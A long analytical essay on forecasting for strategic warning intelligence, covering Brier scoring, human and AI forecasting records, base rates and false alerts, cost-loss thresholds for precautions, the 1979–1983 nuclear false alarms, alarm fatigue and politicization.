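Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards analysts for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an analyst believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, it worsens to 0.25.

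An average of many Brier scores reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events rated at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on rainy days and dry ones.

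Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that separates the two:

average Brier score = V − D + C

V is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and depends only on the events. D measures discrimination, so a larger D improves the score. C measures calibration error and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

### Good scores without a warning

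Suppose that attacks happen in 0.5% of months. A forecaster who says 0.5% every month scores about 0.005 on average, which looks close to perfect, but never warns anyone. In the formula, C and D are both zero, so the whole score is V, or 0.005 × 0.995, which is small because attacks are rare.

The invented figures below compare this person with two others. Each makes 1,000 monthly forecasts, and five of those months end in an attack.

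| Forecaster | Before the five attacks | In the 995 quiet months | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5% every time | 0.5% every time | 0.0050 |
| Jumpy | 20% every time | 20% in 45 months, 0.1% in the rest | 0.0050 |
| Selective | 40% before four, 0.1% before one | 40% in six months, 0.1% in the rest | 0.0034 |

The jumpy forecaster raised the probability sharply before every attack but scored no better than the constant one, because of the 45 quiet months in which it forecast 20%. An official who could take cheap precautions would still much prefer the jumpy forecaster. The selective forecaster scored best of the three, but by only 0.0016, which would be easy to overlook in an average that also covered elections and oil prices.

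An agency can make the difference more visible by comparing each score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. The selective forecaster scores about 32% better than that baseline. The agency should also check its forecasts from the weeks before real attacks, but not those alone, because a forecaster who always said 100% would then score best. Choosing the probability at which to raise the alarm is a separate decision that depends on how harmful false alarms and missed attacks would be.

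Calibration is also hard to check when events are rare. An agency that forecasts attacks on 20 borders every month makes 240 forecasts a year. If it gives a probability of 0.5% each time, it should expect about six attacks in five years. If only three happen, its probabilities may have been twice as high as they should have been, or they may have been right and the period was unusually peaceful.

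### The human record

The best-known evidence that experts forecast badly comes from a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He asked professionals for the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or an American war in the Persian Gulf. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Those who drew on many small ideas were less overconfident than those who relied on one big theory.

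A few years later, ODNI's research arm, IARPA, tested whether anyone could do better. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers belonged to the winning group, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs.

Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 of these volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions between September 2011 and April 2013. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria until the end of January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. On average, the volunteers' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for guessing.

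Their average score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. ACE added up the squared gaps for all the possible answers, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so 0.30 is roughly 0.15 on the scale used above.

The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years, which luck alone would not explain. Training in probability and working in a team, both of which were assigned at random, also improved accuracy. The researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, whose members became known as superforecasters.

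The human forecasting record most relevant to warning comes from working intelligence analysts. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Outside experts judged whether each event had happened. The analysts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts.

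The Canadians and the ACE volunteers answered different questions, so this does not show that the Canadians were better forecasters. The researchers also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge and those without a number. When they counted the vague ones as partly right or unresolved, the average rose only to 0.090. When they counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, it rose to 0.097, which is still a good score, as is 0.090.

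A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to score. It again found good calibration and discrimination, and it found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

The Canadian events were not rare, however. V was 0.240 in the study, which means either about 40% or about 60% of them happened. An analyst can get a very good overall score on such a set and still fail to predict the only war in it.

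The analysts also chose from nine probabilities, none of them between 0 and 10%. They rated one offensive war "very unlikely", or 10%. If the chance of that war had risen tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the scale could not have recorded the increase accurately.

The analysts were generally underconfident: their probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving the probabilities further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But their correction also changes 10% to zero. This improves calibration on average because most "very unlikely" events don't happen, but an official who reads that a war has no chance of happening has no reason to prepare for it. An agency that uses this correction should not adjust the low probabilities of disasters until it has tested them separately.

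The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the Canadian reports. The officials who read the finished reports got the words.

### The machine record

In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, people came third and fourth and another AI system came fifth, among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

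The cup has only about fifty questions a season, and luck plays a large part in the results, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

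In a stricter comparison, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

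A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equal. In the spring contest, the teams had only 99 questions in common, and the results were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the people to a lead of more than two for the bots. The best individual forecasters are also still human. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

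ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a larger and constantly renewed set of questions. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of political violence, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

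Cassi's system, for example, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

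A more serious problem for warning is that the systems can see the market prices. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program can do well on those questions by staying close to what other people already think. An analyst who wants to know whether a general is planning a coup usually has no market to copy, and if there is one, its traders may be as surprised by a coup as everyone else.

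Despite these reservations, several tests show large progress since 2025. An agency that needs a probability for a well-defined event in the next few months now has good reason to ask an AI system for one.

A warning office should not assume that the AI assistant drafting its reports forecasts as well as the specialized systems behind most of AI's forecasting record. Those systems run many searches and combine several models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give one model a news summary and standard instructions, and none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialized systems. A reader who sees "70%" in a machine-generated assessment needs to know which system produced the number and how well that system's past forecasts have scored.

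### Who chose the questions

Forecasting contests need questions that can be settled soon and without argument, so organizers ask about clearly defined events with deadlines. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Good Judgment complains that one of ForecastBench's market questions asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

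Some questions, including several that IARPA chose for ACE, are closer to intelligence work. But even for those, somebody had already identified the danger, worded the question and set the date, so a forecaster who put a low probability on a North Korean nuclear test had still been told to consider one.

The Canadian study avoids part of this problem because its forecasts came from real reports to government. But the analysts chose what to predict, and the researchers could score only the predictions that analysts wrote down. If an analyst never mentioned a coup that then happened, the omission did not lower the score.

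Officials also ask questions that contests seldom include, such as whether moving troops to a border would make an attack less likely or provoke one. Answering that requires a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else happens first. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

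Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause and effect. Attacks may be more common after a government sends troops to a border because governments send troops when they expect an attack. The forecaster has to separate the effect of the troops from the danger that was already there. The institute is using a strategy computer game to study whether AI systems can do this, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real crisis.

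The cup also covers only about four months, while strategic warning can require a forecast several years ahead. A forecaster at the company Mantic, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks people still have the advantage over such periods, but competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this properly.

### How rare the events were

Most contest questions concern events that are reasonably common or continue a trend. Good forecasters start with the base rate and change it only as far as the evidence requires. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for improving an average score, but it is close to how Israeli analysts reasoned in 1973, after earlier Egyptian exercises had ended without a war.

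Forecasts of AI progress are a recent example of the danger. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. An AI system had solved one by September. A well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about one in twenty such predictions, so this failure alone proves little. But the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, probably because they kept relying on past rates of progress after these had stopped being a good guide.

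Forecasting errors can cluster in one subject while the overall average score remains excellent. An agency should therefore examine its scores by subject, especially where conditions have recently changed.

Each month, VIEWS, a public early-warning system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for countries and for smaller areas. It publishes the forecasts in advance, so anyone can score them against what happens. ForecastBench also includes questions about political violence, which it draws from the conflict database ACLED.

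Such forecasts can help an aid agency decide where to send supplies. But most peaceful countries stay peaceful from one month to the next, and most wars continue. A model that repeats last month's figures can therefore score well overall and miss every new war. To judge conflict forecasts as warnings, researchers have to score predictions of new wars separately, and new wars are so rare that a difference between two models' scores may be luck.

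### Whether secret evidence mattered

The public contests don't test how well a system uses secret information. Bots and human contestants work mainly from news, statistics and other material that anyone can find or buy. Most of the subjects also make no effort to deceive the forecasters. Tesla, for example, publishes its deliveries, whereas a government planning a surprise attack hides its preparations. Secret evidence could favour the analyst or the machine, depending on which had access to it.

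The popular claim that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information is based on a comparison between the combined forecasts of the ACE volunteers and prices on a prediction market for intelligence staff. It did not compare individual analysts with superforecasters, and the volunteers' advantage may have come partly from a better way of combining forecasts.

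*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared a market of this kind with the agencies' own written analysis. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts what probabilities the reports implied. The market was more accurate. But those probabilities came from readers rather than the reports' writers, and Mandel later disputed the conclusion for the reports themselves. If a writer meant 90% by "likely" and a reader took it as 65%, the misunderstanding was counted as a bad forecast. That is unfair to the writer's judgement, though an official reading the report could have made the same mistake.

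An agency could run its own test to learn how much secret files improve an AI system's forecasts and whether analysts still add anything. It could ask the system a few hundred questions, with and without the files, and have analysts answer the same questions separately. No agency has published such a test.

### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the kind of rare event that warning intelligence is meant to catch. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that Rhombus Power, a Californian contractor working for an unnamed U.S. government client, used AI to predict the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images.

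If the account is accurate, this was an impressive forecast. Its Brier score would be 0.04. It also came four months before the invasion, which is enough time to send weapons, move embassy staff or try diplomacy. American officials were also warning of an invasion before it began, but few people outside government were this confident in October 2021.

A much worse system could have made the same forecast. Suppose a program gives an 80% chance of invasion to each of ten tense borders, and one invasion happens. The company can truthfully say that it predicted the invasion with 80% certainty. The program's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.58 over all ten borders. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% each time and 0.09 by saying 10%.

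Bayes's rule gives the same result. A program that gives 80% for every border was certain to give 80% for Ukraine, while a careful program might have had, say, a 60% chance of doing so. The careless program was therefore more likely to make the successful forecast, so the forecast is not evidence that Rhombus's program is careful.

Selective publicity makes the problem worse. If twenty companies forecast various wars, one or two will probably have a striking success to advertise, and journalists have little reason to write about the others. According to Bajak, Rhombus also says it alerts its customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. The article gives no count of correct alerts, false alerts or missed launches.

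Rhombus may have a superb record, but one correct forecast is not enough to establish it. A buyer should ask for every forecast the company made over a fixed period, with the original wording and a date that nobody could have changed later. These forecasts should show whether the 80% estimate was steady or a brief peak, what the system predicted about other tense borders, and what it predicted about Ukraine in spring 2021, when Russia also massed troops near the border but did not invade.

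### The question nobody asked

A forecasting system can be perfectly calibrated on every question it receives and still give no warning if nobody asks about the danger. This is the largest gap between the forecasting contests and warning work, and anticipatory intelligence is meant to close it.

AI systems can now do some of that work. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and estimate the probabilities of the answers. Mantic has worked for the British government, though the article doesn't say on what. Shevlane is describing his own industry's products, and none of the major contests scores a system on its choice of questions.

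A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. At that price, an agency could afford to have a machine write 1,000 questions about possible dangers and update every forecast each week, which no team of analysts could do. A sudden rise in one of the probabilities might reveal a danger that nobody had been watching.

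Someone would still have to decide which of the 1,000 events deserve an official's attention. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of happening this month, about five should happen, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The official can't prepare for all of them, and a list that long gives little help in choosing. It would also let the agency claim after almost any disaster that it had considered the possibility.

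A fair test would limit a machine and a group of analysts to the same number of questions. An agency could ask each to list the fifty questions that officials most need to consider over the next six months. After six months, people who had seen neither list would record the events that had surprised the government, and the agency could count how many each list had covered. It would have to repeat the test for several years, since most six-month periods contain few major surprises.

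Someone would also need to check the wording of the questions. "Will Hamas launch more than 100 rockets this month?" and "Will Hamas fighters seize an Israeli army base this month?" are both about an attack from Gaza, but a forecaster could answer the first very accurately for years without ever considering the second. A machine that learned to write questions from past assessments would probably write many like the first. Analysts can add questions based on evidence that has not reached the files, such as an odd remark by a diplomat, and the machine can then check for answers every day.

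## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Even with a probability estimate, someone has to decide how likely a danger must be before it justifies interrupting a minister, moving troops or closing an embassy. Raising that threshold reduces the false alarms that take up officials' time, but more events will then come without warning. AI systems make the threshold harder to choose because they can watch every country at once and write an alert about each in seconds.

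### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose an AI system watches 150 countries for coups, and each country has a 0.5% chance of a coup in any month. A year then has 1,800 country-months, about nine of which will include a coup. The system raises an alert before 80% of coups and wrongly flags only 5% of country-months without a coup.

| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 7 | 90 | 97 |
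| No alert | 2 | 1,701 | 1,703 |
| Total | 9 | 1,791 | 1,800 |

Only about 7% of the alerts come before a coup. Bayes's rule gives the same answer, with prior odds of 1 to 199 and a likelihood ratio of 16.

Catching more coups would barely improve the share of alerts that are right. Even if the system caught all nine, that share would be only about 9%. Because there are so many quiet months, it would help much more to reduce the share of them wrongly flagged from 5% to 1%, which would instead make 29% of alerts right. For half the alerts to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one quiet month in 250. An agency can set the same system to issue fewer alerts, but it will then usually miss more coups.

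### When a doubtful alert justifies action

An alert that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Suppose that a precaution costs C, that a coup without the precaution causes a loss L, and that the precaution averts the whole loss. If the probability of a coup is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. The official should therefore act when

p > C / L

Suppose flying embassy families home costs $1 million, and the government values the harm they would suffer in a coup at $20 million. The threshold is 1 divided by 20, or 5%, so an alert that is right 7% of the time justifies the flight. A government that acted on all 97 alerts would spend $97 million in a year and avert $144 million of harm, even though more than nine in ten evacuations would be unnecessary. If the government valued the harm at only $10 million, the threshold would be 10%, and acting on all the alerts would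 cost $97 million and avert only $72 million of harm.

The 7% is an average. The right probability may be 20% for some alerts and 3% for others. If a system gives each alert its own reliable probability, the official can act on the stronger ones and leave the rest.

Many precautions avert only a fraction e of the loss, which raises the threshold to C / (e × L). An evacuation that averts half of the $20 million has a threshold of 10%, so the 7% alert no longer justifies it. Delay often reduces e, because roads close and flights fill up. A late warning therefore needs a higher probability than an early one to justify the same precaution.

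A precaution can also make the event it guards against more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a neighbouring country will launch an attack that would cost $20 billion, and calling up reserves would cost $1 billion and halve the damage. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $4 billion. Calling up the reserves costs $1 billion plus an expected $2 billion of damage, for a total of $3 billion. But if the call-up frightens the neighbour and doubles the chance of an attack, the expected damage rises to $4 billion and the total to $5 billion, so the government should not call up the reserves.

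### Who should set the threshold

Analysts and AI systems can estimate the probability p and help estimate the price of a flight. But intelligence cannot determine how much a government should spend to protect one family, or how far it should offend an ally for a little more safety. Those are value judgments that officials have the authority to make.

Suppose the coup-warning system has a stricter setting that flags only 1% of quiet months but catches only 45% of coups. It would produce about 22 alerts a year and miss five coups, compared with 97 alerts and two missed coups on the looser setting. If each flight costs $1 million, the stricter setting is better when the harm from each missed coup is valued at $20 million, and the looser one is better at $30 million. The choice depends on that value as well as on the forecasts, so an engineer who picks a setting is making a policy decision.

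A yes-or-no alert hides an assumption about how many false alarms its readers will tolerate, while a probability leaves that decision to them. Roulston and Smith made this point about weather forecasts, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) explain in *Cry Wolf Effect*. A probability also lets government departments that read the same warning act at different thresholds. The foreign ministry might evacuate families at 5%, while the defence ministry waits for 40% before sending a ship.

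### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

In the late 1970s, American officers had to decide when to raise the alarm about a nuclear attack. Infrared satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars tracked objects in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

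Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls with several levels of seriousness. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the number of calls from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Call | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers discuss a non-threatening signal or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
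| Missile display conference, possible threat | Duty officers assess a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers join and order protective steps | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president joins | 0 |

That is about seven calls a day. One of the four threat assessments concerned real missiles, which Soviet submarines had launched in training. Another began on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979), a White House military aide, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that a radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

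On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into NORAD's live display, and operators saw the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack (Wright, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, 2015). According to a memo by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles either, although the display showed more than 200 on their way.

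Brown told President Carter that officers had correctly judged the attack false in less than six minutes. But according to a National Security Archive summary of declassified documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Officers at different posts may have reached different conclusions. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard, according to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

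Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of another such incident. Less than seven months later, a different fault caused more false alarms. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

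*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the false alarm of 3 June. At about 2.25 am, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screen showed no threat until twelve minutes after the first alarm. It later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States.

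Senators Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the first alarm, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The senators accepted that the officer called the conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation too generous, because NORAD had already told the other posts that the data were false.

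On 6 June NORAD's engineers were trying to reproduce the fault when the false missile warnings reappeared. The Strategic Air Command had its crews start their engines again, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call about the alarm ended.

Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, and the cost-loss rule explains why. It was a minor step that the crews could reverse, and bombers still on the ground in a real attack would have had only minutes to escape, so even a tiny probability of attack was enough to justify it. Firing nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm would itself cause the catastrophe, so a launch would require something close to certainty that an attack was under way. The senators also recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is under way should not also be responsible for responding to it.

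Two of the repairs that followed would also help with machine-generated assessments. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see the messages its computers sent to the other posts, so it added a display of them. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would normally first compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors. An official who receives an alarming assessment from an AI system also needs some evidence that did not pass through that system.

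The missile counts on the screens in June 1980 were absurd, which helped the officers reject them. A language model that made a mistake would probably give a believable count and a reason for the attack. That mistake would be more like the test scenario of November 1979, which looked right and which only the satellites and radars contradicted.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at the centre that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer had reported an American missile launch, and within minutes it was reporting five. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

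Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov and his crew found no fault in the equipment or the software, but the satellite's pictures did not show a launch. Petrov also thought the United States was unlikely to attack without warning and would use far more than five missiles if it did. He knew the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before.

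Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but this was at first weak evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could detect missiles only well after launch. Petrov reported the alarm as false, though he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he was far from certain. Investigators later found that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

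Podvig believes the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher command centres would also have assessed it. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. At most, an alarm would have led the leadership to send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Petrov's judgement was good, but the country was also safer because its plans did not require anyone to act on a satellite alarm within minutes.

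### Remembered because they were false

Cases like Petrov's are famous partly because the alarms were false and people doubted them. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the evidence would have been right each time. Petrov's belief that a sudden attack was unlikely also resembles the reasoning of the Israeli analysts in 1973, who were wrong. These cases show that people can recognize a false alarm, but not that the same people would have recognized a real attack.

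Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first, but had no answer.

The number of serious alarms is also too small to prove that people are reliable. If officers had a one-in-six chance of badly mishandling each of the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, they would still have had almost an even chance of getting through all four without a disaster. Podvig describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at one centre put their unit on alert, while those at all the others recognized the mistake.

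During the false missile warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, people had a few minutes to check independent sensors. An official who reads an AI system's summary of secret reports may have neither the time nor an independent source to check. Human review adds little protection if the reviewer's only evidence is the summary itself.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Alarm fatigue occurs when earlier false alarms lead people to ignore an alert that still justifies action. An official who gives an alert a 7% chance of coming true, when 7% of such alerts do, is not suffering from alarm fatigue.

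Much of the evidence on the effect of false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. A hospital nurse in Joplin, Missouri, told Davies (*Do we warn too much*, 2011) that constant warnings and sirens had left people "tone deaf". In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. The likely explanation is that people there ignored warnings, but the study had no data on who took shelter.

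Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But the official false-alarm rate did not predict people's own estimates of how common false alarms were, so it is unclear how the rate affected their behaviour.

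Lim and colleagues found no such effect among more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. Neither the local false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. However, an effect may have been hard to detect because false-alarm rates were high almost everywhere, averaging about 87%. Older research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found no sign of fatigue.

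Officials may react to false alarms differently from householders. The weather service does not tell the public when a warning proves false, whereas an official who evacuates an embassy soon learns that there was no coup. Evacuating an embassy is also far more disruptive than spending an hour in a basement. Both differences could make alarm fatigue worse among officials. Standing orders can prevent that fatigue, since the bomber crews started their engines on 6 June 1980 only three days after a false alarm. But the second alarm was also false, so the orders made the Strategic Air Command repeat its mistake.

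Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues report that after 2012, as the weather service tried harder to avoid them, the share of false warnings fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected beforehand and the amount of notice people received.

### When warnings cost almost nothing

Writing a warning used to take an analyst hours or days, so analysts had a reason to write only the ones they thought mattered. AI systems remove this crude filter. If an agency ran 20 systems as accurate as the coup detector, each for a different danger, officials would receive about 1,900 alerts a year, or five a day, and about 1,800 of the 1,900 would be false.

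Each of those alerts might justify a precaution on its own, but nobody has time to consider them all. C should therefore include the official's attention, and an hour of it should count for more on a day when there are several other dangers to deal with. The agency may leave this out, because it is more likely to face an inquiry for missing an attack than for wasting an official's morning.

A language model can describe in detail how a border incident leads to a blockade, a cyberattack and then a missile strike. Each added step makes the scenario more vivid but less likely. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance of happening. Reading fifty versions of the scenario may make war feel close, but the versions contain no new evidence.

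The precautions that follow a warning can also alarm the other side. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, one official would give no assurance and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If both sides use AI systems to watch each other, one side could take the other's precautions as evidence of an attack before their officials have spoken to each other.

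### Graded alerts and alert budgets

Giving alerts different grades, each with its own precautions, is one way to limit the damage from false alarms. The example below applies the cost-loss rule to an embassy, using invented figures and assuming that each precaution prevents a separate kind of harm.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm it would prevent | Take it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store extra fuel and water | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
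| Fly families home | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Close the embassy | $10 million | $25 million | 40% |

An alert at 7% would lead the ambassador to store supplies and send the families home, but keep the embassy open. The levels of NORAD's conference calls worked similarly, so the system handled thousands of signals while involving senior officers only four times.

Alert grades need clear definitions. If "amber" has no number attached, it can be as ambiguous as the "low probability" that Israeli officials heard in 1973. Moving up a grade can also trigger expensive precautions automatically. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer may have called a higher-level conference only to settle the matter, but doing so launched an aircraft. An agency can also set a lower threshold for ending an alert than for starting it. With a single threshold of 5%, an agency whose forecast moved between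 4.9% and 5.1% each week would repeatedly send families home and bring them back.

A budget limits the total number of alerts, which grades do not. For example, the agency might be allowed to interrupt a minister about coups only 22 times a year. The budget's value depends on how well the system ranks the dangers. With the stricter setting described earlier, 22 alerts would catch about four coups, while 22 chosen at random from the 97 alerts the looser setting would produce would catch fewer than two.

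An alert budget causes difficulty because dangers do not arrive at a steady rate. A regional war may threaten six governments in one week, after the agency has used up its allowance on months of weak alerts. A budget also encourages analysts to save alerts for later, which is dangerous when an early warning would have allowed a cheaper precaution.

The two methods work best together. An agency could limit how many low-grade alerts it sends, since these require only an official's attention, and keep the rest in a list that analysts can search when new evidence arrives. It should send every alert that crosses the threshold for an urgent precaution, however many it has already sent that month. If these urgent alerts become too frequent, the agency should check whether its probabilities are too high, and officials should reconsider the values they gave to C and L.

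## Keeping the assessment independent of what officials want to hear

Politicization can disguise a policy decision as a probability estimate. An official who does not want to evacuate an embassy can say so openly and accept the risk to the families. But it is more comfortable to receive an assessment that puts the chance of a coup at 3% instead of 7%, because the probability is then below the threshold for evacuation and nobody has to defend the decision to stay.

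*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark*, published in 2011 by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, divides politicization into two kinds. In direct politicization, someone bullies analysts into changing a judgement. In indirect politicization, analysts pick up subtle signals about which answers will bring rewards and which will bring trouble. Intelligence managers can do either as easily as politicians can. The indirect kind is harder to prove because nobody has to give an order. Language models are also most exposed to this kind, since they may respond to hints that nobody meant to give.

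### The argument over distance

In 1945 the State Department took over Sherman Kent's wartime research unit and then scattered its staff among the regional offices, where they worked directly for policymakers. Kent resigned the next year. Davis writes in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent thought good administration could cure some of the problems with this arrangement, such as bosses who waste researchers' time on trivial questions, but saw no cure for the tendency to skew analysis to fit a boss's wishes.

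In his 1949 book, however, Kent conceded that being too far from officials was a greater danger than being too close, because analysts would then not know what officials needed. He recommended a separate organization whose staff worked constantly to find out.

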